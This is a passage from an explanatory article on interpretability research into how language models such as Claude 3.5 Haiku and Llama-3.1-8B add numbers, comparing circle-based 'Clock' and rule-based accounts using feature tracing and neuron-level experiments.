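Experiments on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest a mechanism between these two accounts. They replace the MLP layers with a substitute made of many learned features, only a few of them active at a time, and trace how those features influence one another and the answer. For 36 + 59, the model uses separate paths. One estimates the size of the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get something near 92. Another handles last digits, with a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and favours answers ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

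Suppressing the feature for "ends in 6" made the model answer 98. The answer stayed roughly the same size, but its last digit became that of 9 + 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" instead produced 91. The same pattern would have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, so the model doesn't follow it exactly.

The feature for 6 + 9 also becomes active in text that contains no written sum. In a list of references, it helped the model predict the year of a journal's volume 36. That year is 36 plus the year before the first volume, which ended in 9. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

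A short calculation explains why such a model needs steps in between. Suppose a neuron receives f(a) + g(b), a contribution from each number, and is active when the total is positive. Then

[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)].

If the neuron is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both brackets on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be too. The neuron then also responds to 1 + 3 or to 2 + 4, so no neuron of this kind can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. The model first has to detect narrower combinations, such as 6 with 9, and assemble the sum from those.

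These paths resemble the helix, whose circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 give the last digit and whose line and circle of period 100 give the size. Features for "ends in 6" could be pieces of a circle, since a method that allows only a few active features may well split a smooth curve into parts. But some of Claude's features respond to numbers that start with particular digits, and a few smooth waves can't reproduce the sharp edges of those ranges.

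### Neurons that multiply

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected that Llama's more complicated neurons were the reason it fits the Clock less well. Yet the design of these neurons suits the multiplication that the Clock requires. A gated neuron takes two readings of the internal vector, x and y, and outputs

SiLU(x) · y, where SiLU(x) = x/2 + (x/2) tanh(x/2).

The first part contributes xy/2, an exact product. If x varies as a wave in a and y as a wave in b, the neuron multiplies the two waves, as required by the angle-addition identities. It is also not subject to the restriction on neurons that only add.

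Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to the MLP in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. Just before this MLP, they could change the starting month or the offset separately, and the model gave the predicted answer more than 95% of the time. Just after it, changing the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often. They then studied the 28 neurons in this MLP that perform most of the addition, which they had grouped by period.

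In questions about months, days and hours, roughly 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading from each of the two inputs. For example, one neuron with period 5 has one reading that is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and another that is high when the number of hours added leaves remainder 1 after division by 5. The outputs of neurons with the same period combine to point at the angle of the sum on that period's circle. For four hours after 18:00, the combined output on each circle points at the position of 22.

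This is the most detailed picture so far of a language model adding on circles, but it is less clear for ordinary sums. In prompts such as "6+8=", none of the 28 neurons separates its inputs this way. Feucht and colleagues think the two numbers may already be partly merged by layer 18. They could isolate the numbers before this MLP in only about 60% of cases. They call the role of multiplication a hypothesis. Confirming it would require checking that the products have the signs and sizes given by the identities.

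Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post about the same work, describes the neurons as solving several small sums in parallel. For 6 + 8, the remainders after division by 5 are 1 and 3, which add up to 4, and the last digits, 6 and 8, give a sum ending in 4. The post treats the steering experiments as proof that the network computes with the circles. In a footnote, Goodfire is more cautious because of the enlarged circles and calls the account incomplete.

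Llama's errors support the idea that it adds months as ordinary numbers. It answered all the month questions correctly when the sum stayed within 12, as in three months after June, but only 55% of them when the answer passed December. If it added on a circle of twelve months, crossing December would be no harder than any other step. Questions about hours showed the same pattern, with 100% correct when the sum didn't wrap around and 60.6% when it did.

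### Where the accounts disagree

Waves and rules can describe the same neuron. For example, a neuron might receive the input cos(36°(s − 5)) − 0.9, where s is the sum. The cosine is 1 when s ends in 5 and at most 0.81 otherwise, so the neuron is active only for sums ending in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as reading a circle of period 10, and Nikankin and colleagues as applying a rule about the last digit. Nikankin and colleagues regard waves as a real but partial account of how the models calculate, and many of the rules they describe concern remainders.

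The descriptions lead to different predictions about size. If a wave of period 100 makes a neuron active for results from 150 to 180, it should also make the neuron active from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280, unless another signal, such as the straight line, suppresses those responses. A rule about size should make the neuron active over only one range. Testing the range neurons on all results up to 1,000 would show how many of them depend on a circle.

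The accounts also differ on whether the model ever forms a single sum. In the proposed Clock, the later layers all read the sum from one helix, whereas a bag of rules could raise the answer's logit through many separate contributions without forming a sum. Evidence from Llama-3.1-8B supports a single sum. When Feucht and colleagues transplanted the internal sum from 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February rather than 14. Across months, days and hours, such transplants produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. Neurons that only raised the logits of number tokens could not have this effect. Rules could still form the sum or help turn it into an answer.

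The 28 neurons that produce most of the layer's effect are too few for each of the 100 ordered pairs of last digits to have its own. Each neuron must therefore contribute to many different sums, which fits broad waves better than a table of separate cases. The neurons' outputs could still be cruder than the smooth products of the Clock, and other layers may contain such tables.

This evidence doesn't show that all language models add the same way. Feucht and colleagues traced the neurons in one model and don't assume that others work like it. OLMo 2 32B, the exception that Kadlčík and colleagues found, adds almost perfectly but doesn't start from the kind of embeddings that Kantamneni and Tegmark's account would suggest.
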